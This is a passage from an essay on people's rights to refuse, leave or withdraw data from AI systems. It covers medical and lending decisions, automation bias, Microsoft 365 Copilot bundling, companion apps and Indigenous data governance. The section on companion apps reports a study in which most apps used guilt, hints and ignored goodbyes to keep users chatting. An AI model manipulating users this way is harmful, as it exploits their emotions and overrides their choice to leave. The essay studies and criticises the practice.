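Suppose the clinic also uses AI to read a scan of Marit's back and recommend treatment. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) finds that European patients have no specific right to refuse this. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not decisions made with AI medical devices. Patients can refuse a treatment for any reason, including that a computer recommended it. However, *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which examines an English clinical setting, finds it less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples.

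Article 22 could fill part of the gap, and van Kolfschooten proposes interpreting it to protect patients. Much depends on how the clinic uses the tool. In some clinics, software classifies a skin lesion and the doctor examines the same picture. In others, software sorts the images and passes only the borderline ones to a doctor, so no one looks at the rest. After the SCHUFA ruling, the second arrangement is easier to challenge than the first.

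The best-known ethical case for refusal comes from the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning, though not from every machine that contains AI. Doctors help patients work out what they value and choose treatments to match, which a system that only produces a plan may not do. Systems can also be biased in ways that neither patient nor doctor can see. In one widely used American program for selecting patients for extra care, correcting a racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Finally, people may reasonably worry about how AI will affect medicine and society, and want to act on that worry as citizens.

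Ploug and Holm's later paper, *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), identifies weaknesses in the right to refuse as a protection against harm. Patients who refuse avoid a faulty system but do nothing to correct it. They also give up the system's benefits, and as those benefits grow, more patients will feel pushed to accept. Ploug and Holm therefore propose adding a right to a second opinion, which a separate AI system could provide.

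A second opinion from another AI system is a good remedy for a patient who fears a mistake, although two systems trained on similar data could make the same mistake. It does not help a patient who objects to AI's growing role in medicine, because it involves more AI. Patients need both a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI, because the two protect different interests.

Critics of a right to refuse raise three main objections. One is that patients who refuse may get worse care. The studies from around 2020 that Ploug and Holm cite found AI roughly equal to doctors at reading medical images, and systems have improved since, so patients who refuse probably give up more now. But adults may refuse even treatment that would save their lives, so this is a reason to warn Marit about the risk, not to overrule her. The objection is also weaker for some patients. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues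 (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, point out that refusal can be a rational choice for people underrepresented in the developers' test data.

Another objection is that a radiologist who reads scans without AI for a few patients has less time for everyone else. Temsah and colleagues distinguish between keeping AI out of one's own care and requiring a hospital to maintain a separate service, which they find much harder to justify. They also insist that refusal should not lead to coercion, disadvantage or a reduction in otherwise appropriate care. These positions conflict when a hospital has reorganised its work around AI, because patients who refuse are then at a disadvantage unless the hospital keeps some of the old service.

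Finally, AI may be impossible to separate from the rest of a doctor's work, because language models can search the literature, summarise records and suggest diagnoses within the same software. A patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study about stroke care, said, "You don’t ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers". This argument is persuasive for a search engine but not for a program that recommends surgery. Temsah and colleagues suggest that doctors ask what the patient objects to, say which uses they can avoid, and record the agreement. Marit might accept an AI summary of her records but want a radiologist to interpret the scan.

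### Why refusal needs an alternative

A hospital could grant Marit a right to refuse and have nobody available to read her scan. The argument that this is no right at all has three premises:

1. A right to refuse is real only if people can use it without losing something they are otherwise entitled to.
2. Where people are entitled to a service or a fair decision, they lose it by refusing AI if there is no adequate human alternative.
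3. Marit is entitled to care for her back and to fair consideration of her loan application.
4. Therefore, her right to refuse AI at the clinic and the bank is real only if each has an adequate human alternative.

The first premise is the no-penalty standard. A hospital could reject it by saying it promised only not to interfere, but then Marit's right would be useless whenever she most needed it. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a survey about AI in health care, one respondent said that without an equally available option "it’s not really a right that can be enacted". *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* likewise treats a clinically reasonable alternative as necessary for meaningful refusal.

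The argument doesn't establish who should pay for the alternative. The strongest reason for the organisation to pay is that it took the human option away. A bank that replaced its loan officers to save money can reasonably spend some of the savings on customers who still want a loan officer. A rural clinic that never had a radiologist took nothing away, so its duty may extend only to referring Marit elsewhere.

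An adequate alternative can differ from the AI service, but it has to answer the same question under the same criteria. A competent person with the authority to decide has to give the answer soon enough for it to be useful and at no extra charge. Competence may be the hardest condition to maintain. Some respondents to the PEG-AI survey worried that doctors would lose the skill to read scans once AI reports became normal. To prevent this, hospitals would need to keep some staff in practice, which would also help when the software fails.

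### What human reviewers add

Human review is worth little if the reviewer simply agrees with the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
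|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After a wrong suggestion, even the most experienced group read fewer than half the scans correctly. The study was small, and the radiologists knew they were not treating real patients. But Ploug and Holm expect deference to be more common under time pressure, and an employee clearing a queue of loan appeals is usually in a hurry.

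Reviewers do better when they have information the system lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a time, a technical fault made their software show wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, apparently because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

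The bank's reviewer should therefore read Marit's file and her explanation, and write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. This would take longer than approving the system's answer, but it would give Marit an independent judgement. It would also make contesting the decision more useful, because her explanation may be the only new information the reviewer gets.

Few people ask for a review. In 2023, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, a health insurance scheme mostly for older Americans, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of those, so fewer than one denial in ten changed.

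These figures cover decisions by people as well as software. They don't show that four in five denials were wrong, since people probably appeal their strongest cases and often add missing paperwork. But the 88% of denials that nobody appealed probably included some mistakes too. Review on request mainly helps people who have the time and confidence to ask, so an organisation should also check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appeals.

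### Is a three-week wait a penalty?

Suppose the bank's AI system decides on a loan in ten minutes and a loan officer takes three weeks. The bank could argue that the speed is a benefit of using the AI, and that applicants who refuse the AI give up that benefit, much as volunteers who leave a drug trial stop receiving the experimental drug. On this view, Marit still gets a fair decision, which is all she is entitled to.

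This argument is convincing if everyone waited three weeks before the bank bought the system and the bank still employs enough officers. It is much less so if the bank has caused the delay. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and one officer can handle 25. If 2.5% of applicants ask for a person to decide, one officer is enough. If 10% do, 100 applications arrive in the first week and 75 remain at the end of it, which is three weeks of work. A week later the queue is six weeks long. The bank could end the delay by hiring three more officers, so the wait reflects its staffing more than the time a careful decision takes.

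The purpose of the loan also matters. If Marit is buying a flat and the seller will wait only two weeks, a decision that takes three weeks is no better than a refusal. Patients are entitled to timely care whichever method the hospital uses, and a three-week wait for a scan might be acceptable for an old back problem but dangerous for a suspected tumour.

A wait is a penalty if it makes the decision useless to the person, or if it is longer than a properly staffed human service would need. Otherwise the person is only missing an extra benefit. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to respond to a request to review a decision, and it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. A bank could meet this deadline and still penalise Marit, so it should publish its usual waiting times for both routes and offer a faster route to people with a real deadline.

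This test needs revisiting as habits change. Once sellers expect buyers to have a loan decision within a day, a three-week wait may shut out anyone who wants a person to decide, even if that wait was normal in 2020.

### When refusal should yield

Fraud screening is the clearest case for not letting people opt out. A bank has less than a second to check a card payment for signs of theft, so no person could do the job. And if customers could opt out, thieves would do so first, at other customers' expense. The preamble to the EU's GDPR mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something that national law may authorise. Customers should still be able to reach a person quickly if the system freezes their account by mistake, and the bank should not reuse the screening data to set their interest rates.

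The right to refuse may also need limits when a refusal would endanger someone else. Some hospitals use AI to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. A patient could reasonably ask for a doctor to read the X-ray instead, but not to enter a shared ward unscreened. If no doctor is available that day, the hospital can ask the patient to wait in a separate room, which protects other patients while respecting the objection to AI.

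Some systems make a single decision about many people. If a program ranks patients for donated kidneys, letting a doctor judge one patient separately would change the other patients' places. Those patients need a say in the ranking rules and a way to correct their own records. In an emergency, a stroke patient who refuses AI may lose brain function while the hospital looks for a specialist to replace the software. Ethicists who support a right to refuse AI in medicine also accept that it can be overridden if the cost is too high or other patients would lose adequate care.

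An organisation that wants to override a refusal should have to show that letting people withdraw would harm others or defeat the system's purpose, and that no human alternative could prevent this. Saving money is not enough by itself, and neither is what the organisation calls the system, because a lender could call its whole credit score a "fraud check" to stop anyone from opting out.

Marit's loan does not qualify for an exception. The bank has reason to worry that people with poor records would be the first to avoid the score, but it can address this by giving its loan officer the same financial records and lending criteria. Marit would then have the right to have a person decide what an unpaid debt means, but not to hide the debt. The research rule carries over to lending with the change that applicants can refuse the automated decision but cannot withdraw the facts any lender would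 need.

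## Leaving a product that has AI built into it

A bank customer who refuses an automated decision can remain a customer. People who dislike the AI in their office software or messaging app are usually told that nobody makes them use the product. That reply assumes that they are free to leave and that those who stay have accepted the AI. David Hume attacked the same assumption about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748).

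### When staying counts as agreeing

Some of Hume's contemporaries held that a government's authority rests on its subjects' consent. Few subjects could remember consenting, so they argued that anyone who stays in a country has tacitly agreed to obey its ruler. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He added that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

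He added that staying can imply consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice. His best example of such consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Someone who buys a new subscription with an AI assistant in it is like that foreigner. Someone whose word processor gains an assistant after ten years of use is closer to the passenger, although leaving would not kill them as it would the passenger.

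Hume thought governments could still have authority, but on some basis other than consent. Likewise, a company may have good reasons to add AI to a product that customers can hardly leave, but it can't treat their staying as proof that they agreed.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) contrasts leaving an organisation (exit) with complaining in order to change it (voice). Exit puts pressure on a firm when customers can go somewhere better. If the three carmakers in a market all sell unsafe cars, drivers who switch between them give none of them a reason to improve. Exit can also protect a bad organisation by removing its critics. In a passage that the Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman suggests that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to give the critics who make them most uncomfortable a way out. An obscure setting for turning off an AI feature could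 serve the same purpose by satisfying the few people who complain about it.

These arguments and the no-penalty standard suggest four tests of whether Marit is free to leave a product because of its AI:

1. An alternative exists that does the same job without the AI.
2. She knows about it, or would find it without special effort.
3. She can bear the cost of moving, in money, time and lost work.
4. She loses nothing unrelated to the AI.

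Leaving a product always involves some burden, so the third test can't require that there be none. A company is most clearly at fault when it created the burden itself, for example by tying the AI to something people already depended on.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs, with online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher yearly prices. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*.

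Microsoft had told subscribers with automatic renewal about the change in a blog post and two emails. In the first email, which *Australia Action* quotes from the regulator's court papers, Microsoft explained that the new price would apply unless subscribers cancelled or turned off recurring billing. Those who continued would keep their online storage, their security features and the new AI features. Neither email mentioned the "Classic" plans, which offered the existing features without Copilot at the old price. Subscribers learned of these plans only if they opened their account page, chose to cancel and went on to the next screen.

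A Personal subscriber therefore had three ways to avoid Copilot, one of them well hidden:

| Way out | Yearly price | What the subscriber gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Copilot off in the programs (from January 2025) | A$159 | Copilot, while still paying the higher price |
| Move to the Classic plan | A$109 | Copilot, and possibly new features of other kinds |
| Cancel | None | Word, Excel, Outlook and the rest of the package |

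Cancelling fails the fourth test, because people who objected to an AI assistant would have lost their spreadsheets and email program too. It may also fail the third. The ACCC argues that the bundle has few substitutes and that many people would be reluctant to give it up. The Classic plan did much better on cost but failed the test of knowledge. It also nearly failed the fourth test, since subscribers might have missed later improvements to Word unrelated to AI.

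Microsoft (2025) apologised ten days after the regulator's court filing, admitting that it could have been clearer to all subscribers about the plan, "not just to those who opted to cancel". It offered to refund the price difference to Australians who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025. For monthly Personal subscribers, that was A$5 a month, or about A$60 for a year. Some eligible customers received a faulty link, according to CX Today's *Microsoft's refund glitch deepens customer trust challenge amid Australian legal action*. People who missed the email or did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan without a refund, so the remedy, like the price rise, depended on whether subscribers acted.

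In court, Microsoft has defended itself more firmly. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes its main arguments. Microsoft says that software subscribers expect changes, so adding Copilot was an ordinary update. It describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary product for people who were already leaving, and says it had no duty to advertise it. It also points out that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a January 2025 blog post mentioned Classic.

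The law firm Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed. Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader, and a company that lists customers' choices but omits the cheapest may mislead them. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published this forecast in July 2026.

Whatever the court decides, the retention argument doesn't help Microsoft show that subscribers were free to refuse Copilot. If Classic was a real alternative, most subscribers didn't know about it, and if it was only a concession to people who were cancelling, everyone else had to choose between paying for Copilot and losing the whole package. The argument about updates is stronger, because subscribers do expect new features and few would want to approve each one. But they don't usually expect a new feature to raise the price by 45%, and a change that large is a good time to ask for their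 agreement again.

Microsoft had a considerable financial incentive not to tell subscribers about the Classic plan. If all 2.7 million people had paid the extra A$40 to A$50 for a year, Microsoft would have received between A$108 million and A$135 million. The true figure is lower because some people cancelled or switched to the Classic plan.

Complaints did more than departures to expose the problem. The ACCC says consumers' reports and discussions on forums such as Reddit alerted it to the Classic plan, which people had discovered while cancelling. Political scientists who have formally modelled Hirschman's ideas conclude that complaints are effective only if the people complaining could leave. Critics of those models reply that people who can't leave have the strongest reason to organise. The Australian case partly supports both views, since the first customers to find the plan were trying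 to leave, but their complaints had an effect because a regulator had the power to sue.

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) followed in June with an investigation into whether Microsoft had moved customers to a more expensive plan by default without clearly explaining the AI services. It is also considering whether this was an "aggressive practice" that unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice. That question suits AI bundling better than the Australian one, because a company could describe a bundle honestly and still leave people no reasonable way to refuse it.

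Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a case on Microsoft 365 subscriptions on 27 July 2026, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). It has made no finding and plans an update by the end of the year. British subscribers on annual plans paid £25 a year more than Classic customers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Subscription Prices Probed by UK Regulator*, and the case concerns whether they knew about Classic. The regulator is using general consumer law because new British rules on subscription contracts will not apply until spring 2027. TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* connects the case with another on Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, whose fees for ending a membership early may have unfairly held customers to their contracts.

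None of this covers people who use the software at work. Suppose Marit took a job with an accounting firm that had bought Microsoft 365 with Copilot. Only the firm could change the plan, and she could leave the software only by leaving the job. A decision in a separate British investigation into Microsoft's position in business software is due by February 2027, according to the CMA. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* explains that the investigation includes the Copilot features that work with the office programs. More competition would give employers a better choice of software, but employees would still need their employer's permission to work without the assistant.

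### Features without a switch, and one switch for everything

Some companies add AI to a free product and give users no way to remove it. Google treated AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, as a core part of search and did not let users turn them off. Users could see only links by clicking a "Web" filter after each search. In 2025 Meta added a button for its AI assistant to WhatsApp, and users in Europe complained that they could not remove it.

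Search comes closer to passing the four tests. Rival search engines exist, DuckDuckGo lets people turn off its AI answers, and changing engines takes a minute. Marit might get slightly worse results, but she wouldn't lose her email or her photographs. Knowledge is again the weak point, because few people know how easy the change is.

WhatsApp is harder to leave because Marit's running club and her children's school use it. If she moved to a rival app with better privacy, she would lose contact with people who aren't on it. But she can ignore the assistant's button, and Meta says the assistant reads only the messages people share with it, so she has less reason to leave and the difficulty matters less. It would matter more if Meta began to summarise everyone's chats by default, and a right to switch such features off would protect her better than a right to change apps.

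Mozilla took the opposite approach in February 2026, when it gave its Firefox browser a single control that blocks all generative AI features, including any Mozilla adds later. People who want some of these features can choose them individually. Covering future features is the most valuable part, because otherwise Marit would have to check the settings after every update.

A master switch needs a clear definition of AI. Firefox's switch covers translation, which many people who dislike chatbots find useful, and few would want a switch that disabled their email spam filter. The company should therefore list what the switch turns off and let people turn individual features back on. A browser's switch also can't remove AI from the websites people visit. Within one product, though, a master switch passes all four tests, provided that the company keeps it where people can find it and doesn't charge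 them for features they have turned off.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. The apps are easy to close, but a person may find it hard to end the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined what happens when a user says goodbye.

Researchers had a language model play a user saying goodbye to six popular apps, and collected 1,200 of the apps' replies. They looked for six tactics, including making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and describing the character physically holding the user back. Five of the apps used such tactics, in about 37% of farewells on average. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none. The figure shows how the apps respond to a typical goodbye, but because the users were simulated,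 it may not match the share in longer relationships.

The researchers then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with an AI companion and received either a plain or a manipulative reply when they said goodbye. The manipulative replies increased activity after the farewell, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. The absolute increase was smaller than that multiple suggests, because people who received a plain reply sent almost nothing more.

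Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Someone who writes again to find out what the chatbot was hinting at, or to tell it to stop, has not changed her mind about leaving, but a company that measured only time in the app would count both cases as successes. In the last experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, particularly when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

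The participants had no history with the chatbot. People who have talked to a companion every night for a year might recognise its habits and ignore them, or might feel the guilt much more strongly. The experiments can't show which, but the second possibility is a good reason for caution, because people attached to a companion find it hardest to leave.

The first American laws on companion chatbots barely address how users end a conversation. New York's requires regular reminders that the companion is not human, and California's requires reminders to take a break for users known to be minors. Both also require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but neither requires a chatbot to stop when a user says goodbye. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further, requiring companies that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way to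 exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. Such a rule would cost companies little to follow, and inspectors could easily test it by saying goodbye to a chatbot many times and counting how often it fails to stop.

### Orderly termination

Medical researchers have duties to volunteers who decide to leave a study. Under the Common Rule, where appropriate, researchers must tell volunteers in advance about the consequences of withdrawing and the "procedures for orderly termination of participation". Suppose a volunteer in a trial takes a heart drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly. If he wants to leave, the researchers should explain how to reduce the dose, offer a last safety check and refer him back to his regular doctor, though he can refuse all of this. If researchers end the study themselves, international standards for trials require them to tell the participants promptly and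 make sure that they get appropriate treatment and follow-up.

The duty also applies to AI, with changes. Most people can stop using a chatbot without harm, so what a company owes a person should depend on how much she has come to rely on the product. It owes her nothing for a search summary, but it owes her more for an assistant that holds her records, acts for her or provides companionship.

Marit's chat history and saved memories are the simplest case. If she can't take them with her, a new assistant has to learn again how she likes her letters written and who her clients are. The GDPR's right to data portability, in Article 20, lets people get a copy of the data they provided, in a common machine-readable format. It applies only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process the data, and regulators' guidance excludes data the company has inferred. A saved note that Marit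 "prefers short answers" may be an inference, so the law may not cover the memories that would help her most. A company should export them anyway, in a form other assistants can read, before it deletes the account.

AI agents need more care because they act on people's behalf. Suppose Marit lets an agent read her email, send invoices to her clients and pay her suppliers. Closing her account with the agent's developer may not cancel the permissions she gave it at her email provider and her bank. It may also leave work half done, such as an invoice that the agent has sent but not recorded. An orderly exit would take four steps:

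1. The agent stops starting new tasks.
2. The company gives Marit a list of unfinished tasks and scheduled payments, and she decides which to complete.
3. The company cancels the agent's access to every connected account and deletes its stored passwords and access keys.
4. Marit receives a list of the accounts concerned, so that she can check each one herself.

The order matters because the agent could not complete a payment due that afternoon if the company cancelled access first. But in an emergency, such as an agent emptying her account, Marit needs to be able to cut off access at once and sort out the unfinished work later.

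Sometimes a company withdraws a model that people still want to use. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had relied on for over a year. After protests, it restored GPT-4o to paying users within days. When it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Businesses that build on a developer's models often get longer notice, and Anthropic, for instance, promises them at least 60 days. Individuals have less technical help than businesses, so there is little reason to give them less time.

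Giving users notice before retiring a model can conflict with other people's withdrawals. A developer that has promised to retire any model trained on Marit's chats within 12 months can't keep that model indefinitely for users who are fond of it. The developer can satisfy both groups by announcing the retirement date when it releases the model and reminding users three months before that date. People who rely on the model would then have time to test a successor, without any added wait for those who had withdrawn their data.

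Users who depend on a chatbot may need to stop gradually, as patients on some drugs do. Character.AI, a large companion service, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. Four weeks is short for a teenager who has confided in a chatbot for a year, but it is far better than losing it without warning. A service that closes could also let users save their conversations, tell them plainly that the closure is the company's decision and not their fault, and direct anyone in distress to a person who can help.

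Care of this kind can easily become another way to keep people from leaving. A message such as "Before you go, are you sure you will be all right?" might come from a conscientious company or from one of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested. As in a clinical trial, leaving should not depend on answering questions. A companion service could close the account when the user asks, and only then offer help, once, in the company's name rather than the companion's voice.

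## People who never agreed, and groups

A user who closes an account can take back, at most, what she put into it. But much of what AI systems hold or can infer about a person can come from other people. Suppose Marit is getting divorced. Her sister may have pasted Marit's messages into a chatbot to ask how to support her, and Marit's bank may assess her as a borrower using a system trained on thousands of other people's records. Marit has nothing to withdraw from in either case because she never took part.

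### What other people supply

The sister's settings determine whether the company may train on those messages, because Marit's opt-out covers only her own account. Marit could object under the GDPR if she knew about the conversation, but the company would have to search other customers' chats to find it. It would work better for a chat service to leave pasted messages and photographs of other people out of training by default, since the user who uploads them can't agree on anyone else's behalf. That would still miss whatever the sister wrote about Marit in her own words, which a company could exclude only by leaving out most conversations about family and friends.

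The owner of a public website chooses whether to refuse AI crawlers, though sometimes nobody makes a deliberate choice. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing software or search optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable ones refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If a careful newspaper and a rumour site both wrote about Marit, a developer who respected every signal would be more likely to train on the rumour site's page.

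### Predicting Marit without Marit

Suppose the bank has lent to 10,000 self-employed people with similar incomes and debts, including Marit. She repaid her loan, but 800 of the others defaulted. A simple model gives everyone in the group the same risk of default, 800 divided by 10,000, or 8%. The bank refuses new loans to anyone whose risk is above 7%.

| Records in the data | People | Defaults | Predicted risk for Marit |
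|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including Marit | 10,000 | 800 | 8.000% |
| Everyone except Marit | 9,999 | 800 | 8.001% |
| A random half | 5,000 | About 400 | About 8% |
| Everyone except 108 people who defaulted | 9,892 | 692 | 6.996% |

The bank refuses Marit whether or not she is in the data. Even if half the group left at random, the estimate would usually stay within about half a percentage point of 8%. It would fall below 7% only if at least 108 people who defaulted left, and such selective withdrawal would distort the score. One person matters more in a small group. If the bank had data on only ten similar borrowers, including Marit, and one of the others had defaulted, removing her would raise the predicted risk from 10% to 11.1%.

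Better methods of removing data can't solve this problem, because even a model retrained without Marit's data makes nearly the same prediction about her.

Marit has more control over the facts a company feeds into a finished model. Target could guess that a customer was pregnant only if it could see her purchases, so a customer who paid cash without a loyalty card would have been much harder to identify. Withholding facts doesn't help with a loan, because the bank needs to know Marit's income. For cases like hers, the law has to limit the predictions or what organisations do with them. Pistilli and Trevelin mention a proposal to extend the legal definition of health data to include inferred health information. Such a rule would protect a pregnant customer whether or not her purchases helped train the system.

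### What a relative's sample reveals

Genetic researchers face a similar problem. Full siblings share about half their DNA on average, so if Marit's sister gives a biobank a sample and has inherited a rare variant that raises the risk of cancer, Marit has about a one in two chance of carrying it. If her mother and her daughter both carry it, she almost certainly does too, although nobody has tested her. Marit can leave the biobank and have her sample destroyed, but her relatives' samples will reveal as much about her as before. In 2018, Californian police identified a serial killer through distant relatives who had put their DNA profiles on genealogy websites.

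In a small community, a few samples can reveal something about everyone. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* cites criticism of researchers who recruit Indigenous people in cities with individual consent but without consulting the community. *From biocolonialism to emancipation*, on research with Indigenous Australians, supports asking the community as well, partly to protect members who are not in the study. It also reports the view that broad consent is not enough, because it can't stop stigmatising findings from being published. The UK Biobank participants who were happy to delegate such decisions had less reason to fear findings about their group.

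AI makes the problem harder in one way, because Marit can talk to her sister about a DNA test but can't find the other 9,999 borrowers. Asking the community can be used for AI only where there is a community that can answer.

### The Havasupai take back their blood

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in 2010, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. From 1990 researchers took blood from more than 200 people, or about 400 by another account. They soon concluded that diabetes was spreading too fast for genes to explain it.

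Researchers at several institutions kept using the samples. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), they produced at least four doctoral dissertations and other papers, including work on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. The court had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour at that stage of the case, and Markow has denied wrongdoing.

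*Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that the donors believed the study was only about diabetes, though they had signed a form allowing research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". That wording arguably covers schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covers migration.

In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended the defence of a dissertation based on the samples and asked how the researchers had obtained permission, but got no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation. Some donors said they had become afraid to visit a clinic or give blood for their own treatment.

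The tribe and 52 of its members sued separately. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe had brought on its members' behalf, but let it pursue others in its own name. The case settled in April 2010. A joint statement (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010) announced an apology, the return of the blood samples to the tribe, and cooperation on projects such as a new clinic and a high school. The regents also paid $700,000 to 41 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010).

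In this case, the tribe withdrew as a group. Under the settlement, individuals received money and the tribe received the blood, almost two decades after most of the donations. The announced terms did not include retracting the published work. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a tribe has a right to withdraw its members' samples.

A people could make the same demand about recordings of its elders in an AI training set. The developer could return the files and delete its copies, but it couldn't hand back what a model had learned from them, so getting agreement beforehand matters even more for the recordings than it did for the blood.

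### What Indigenous data rules ask for

Since 1998, First Nations in Canada have had principles known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession of their data. The better-known CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are a response to the open science movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but largely overlooks the people the data describe.

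The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) treats the CARE principles as a minimum and gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist. It also applies the principles to data that researchers have already collected, so a people that nobody consulted at the start can still claim a say.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) advises governments and companies to respect collective as well as individual consent and to provide for returning data, including when generative AI systems use the data. The advice is not binding, and according to the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces are already being scraped without consent.

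The expert mechanism's definition of Indigenous data includes any information that "may affect" Indigenous Peoples. Read literally, that would cover newspaper reports and court judgments, and a right to withdraw those would conflict with free expression. The case for collective control is much stronger for genetic samples, sacred knowledge and recordings that a community made itself. The mechanism accepts that expectations can't be the same for every kind of data.

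Norway shows how collective consent can work. Health researchers there need both individual and collective consent to study the Sámi as a group or to work in places where many Sámi live (Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson, 2026, *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*). A committee that the Norwegian Sámi Parliament appointed in 2020 gives or refuses collective consent. Elsewhere in the Sámi homeland, it is largely up to researchers whether to ask for it. The GDPR does little to fill this gap because it gives rights mainly to individuals.

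The board of SAMINOR, a health survey in Sámi and non-Sámi areas of Norway, checks for collective consent before it releases data, and researchers then sign a contract with an end date. A community could use a similar licence to let an AI developer train on its recordings for two years, then decline to renew it. The developer would have to leave the recordings out of later models, but could keep using the old model unless the licence also required its retirement.

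### Unions and data trusts

Marit has no bargaining power over OpenAI, which can easily do without her chats, but a group may have some. The American actors' union won its agreements on AI voices after members voted almost unanimously to authorise a strike, partly over AI. The actors' power came mainly from their labour, which studios needed every day. Chatbot users have no comparable work to withhold and no union to organise them.

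A data trust could partly replace one by having a board manage access to people's data on their behalf. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a 2021 workshop on genetic research with American Indian and Alaska Native people considered this a promising model. For chats, a trust could agree with a company on permitted uses and a date for retiring old models, then withdraw all its members' conversations if the company broke the terms. Marit would make one decision, when she joined. But companies have little reason to accept a trust's instructions unless a law requires it, and the trust would need funding from someone other than the companies it bargains with.

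### How many people must leave

People can also withhold data together without a contract. *Data Leverage* (2020) calls this a data strike, whether participants stop supplying data or use privacy laws to delete what a company already holds. The paper suggests estimating a strike's effect from learning curves, which show how a model improves with more data.

For a simple estimate like the bank's, random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If 10% of them leave at random, the error grows by about 5%. If half leave, it grows by about 41%, and it doubles only when three-quarters have left. A strike by a small, random share of users would therefore barely reduce the estimate's accuracy.

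Evidence from language models is no more encouraging for strikers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without pages from websites that refuse crawlers, and found no significant loss from leaving those pages out. The models were small by commercial standards, and any loss could grow as more sites refuse. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss project that left out such pages at full scale and still trained a working family of models.

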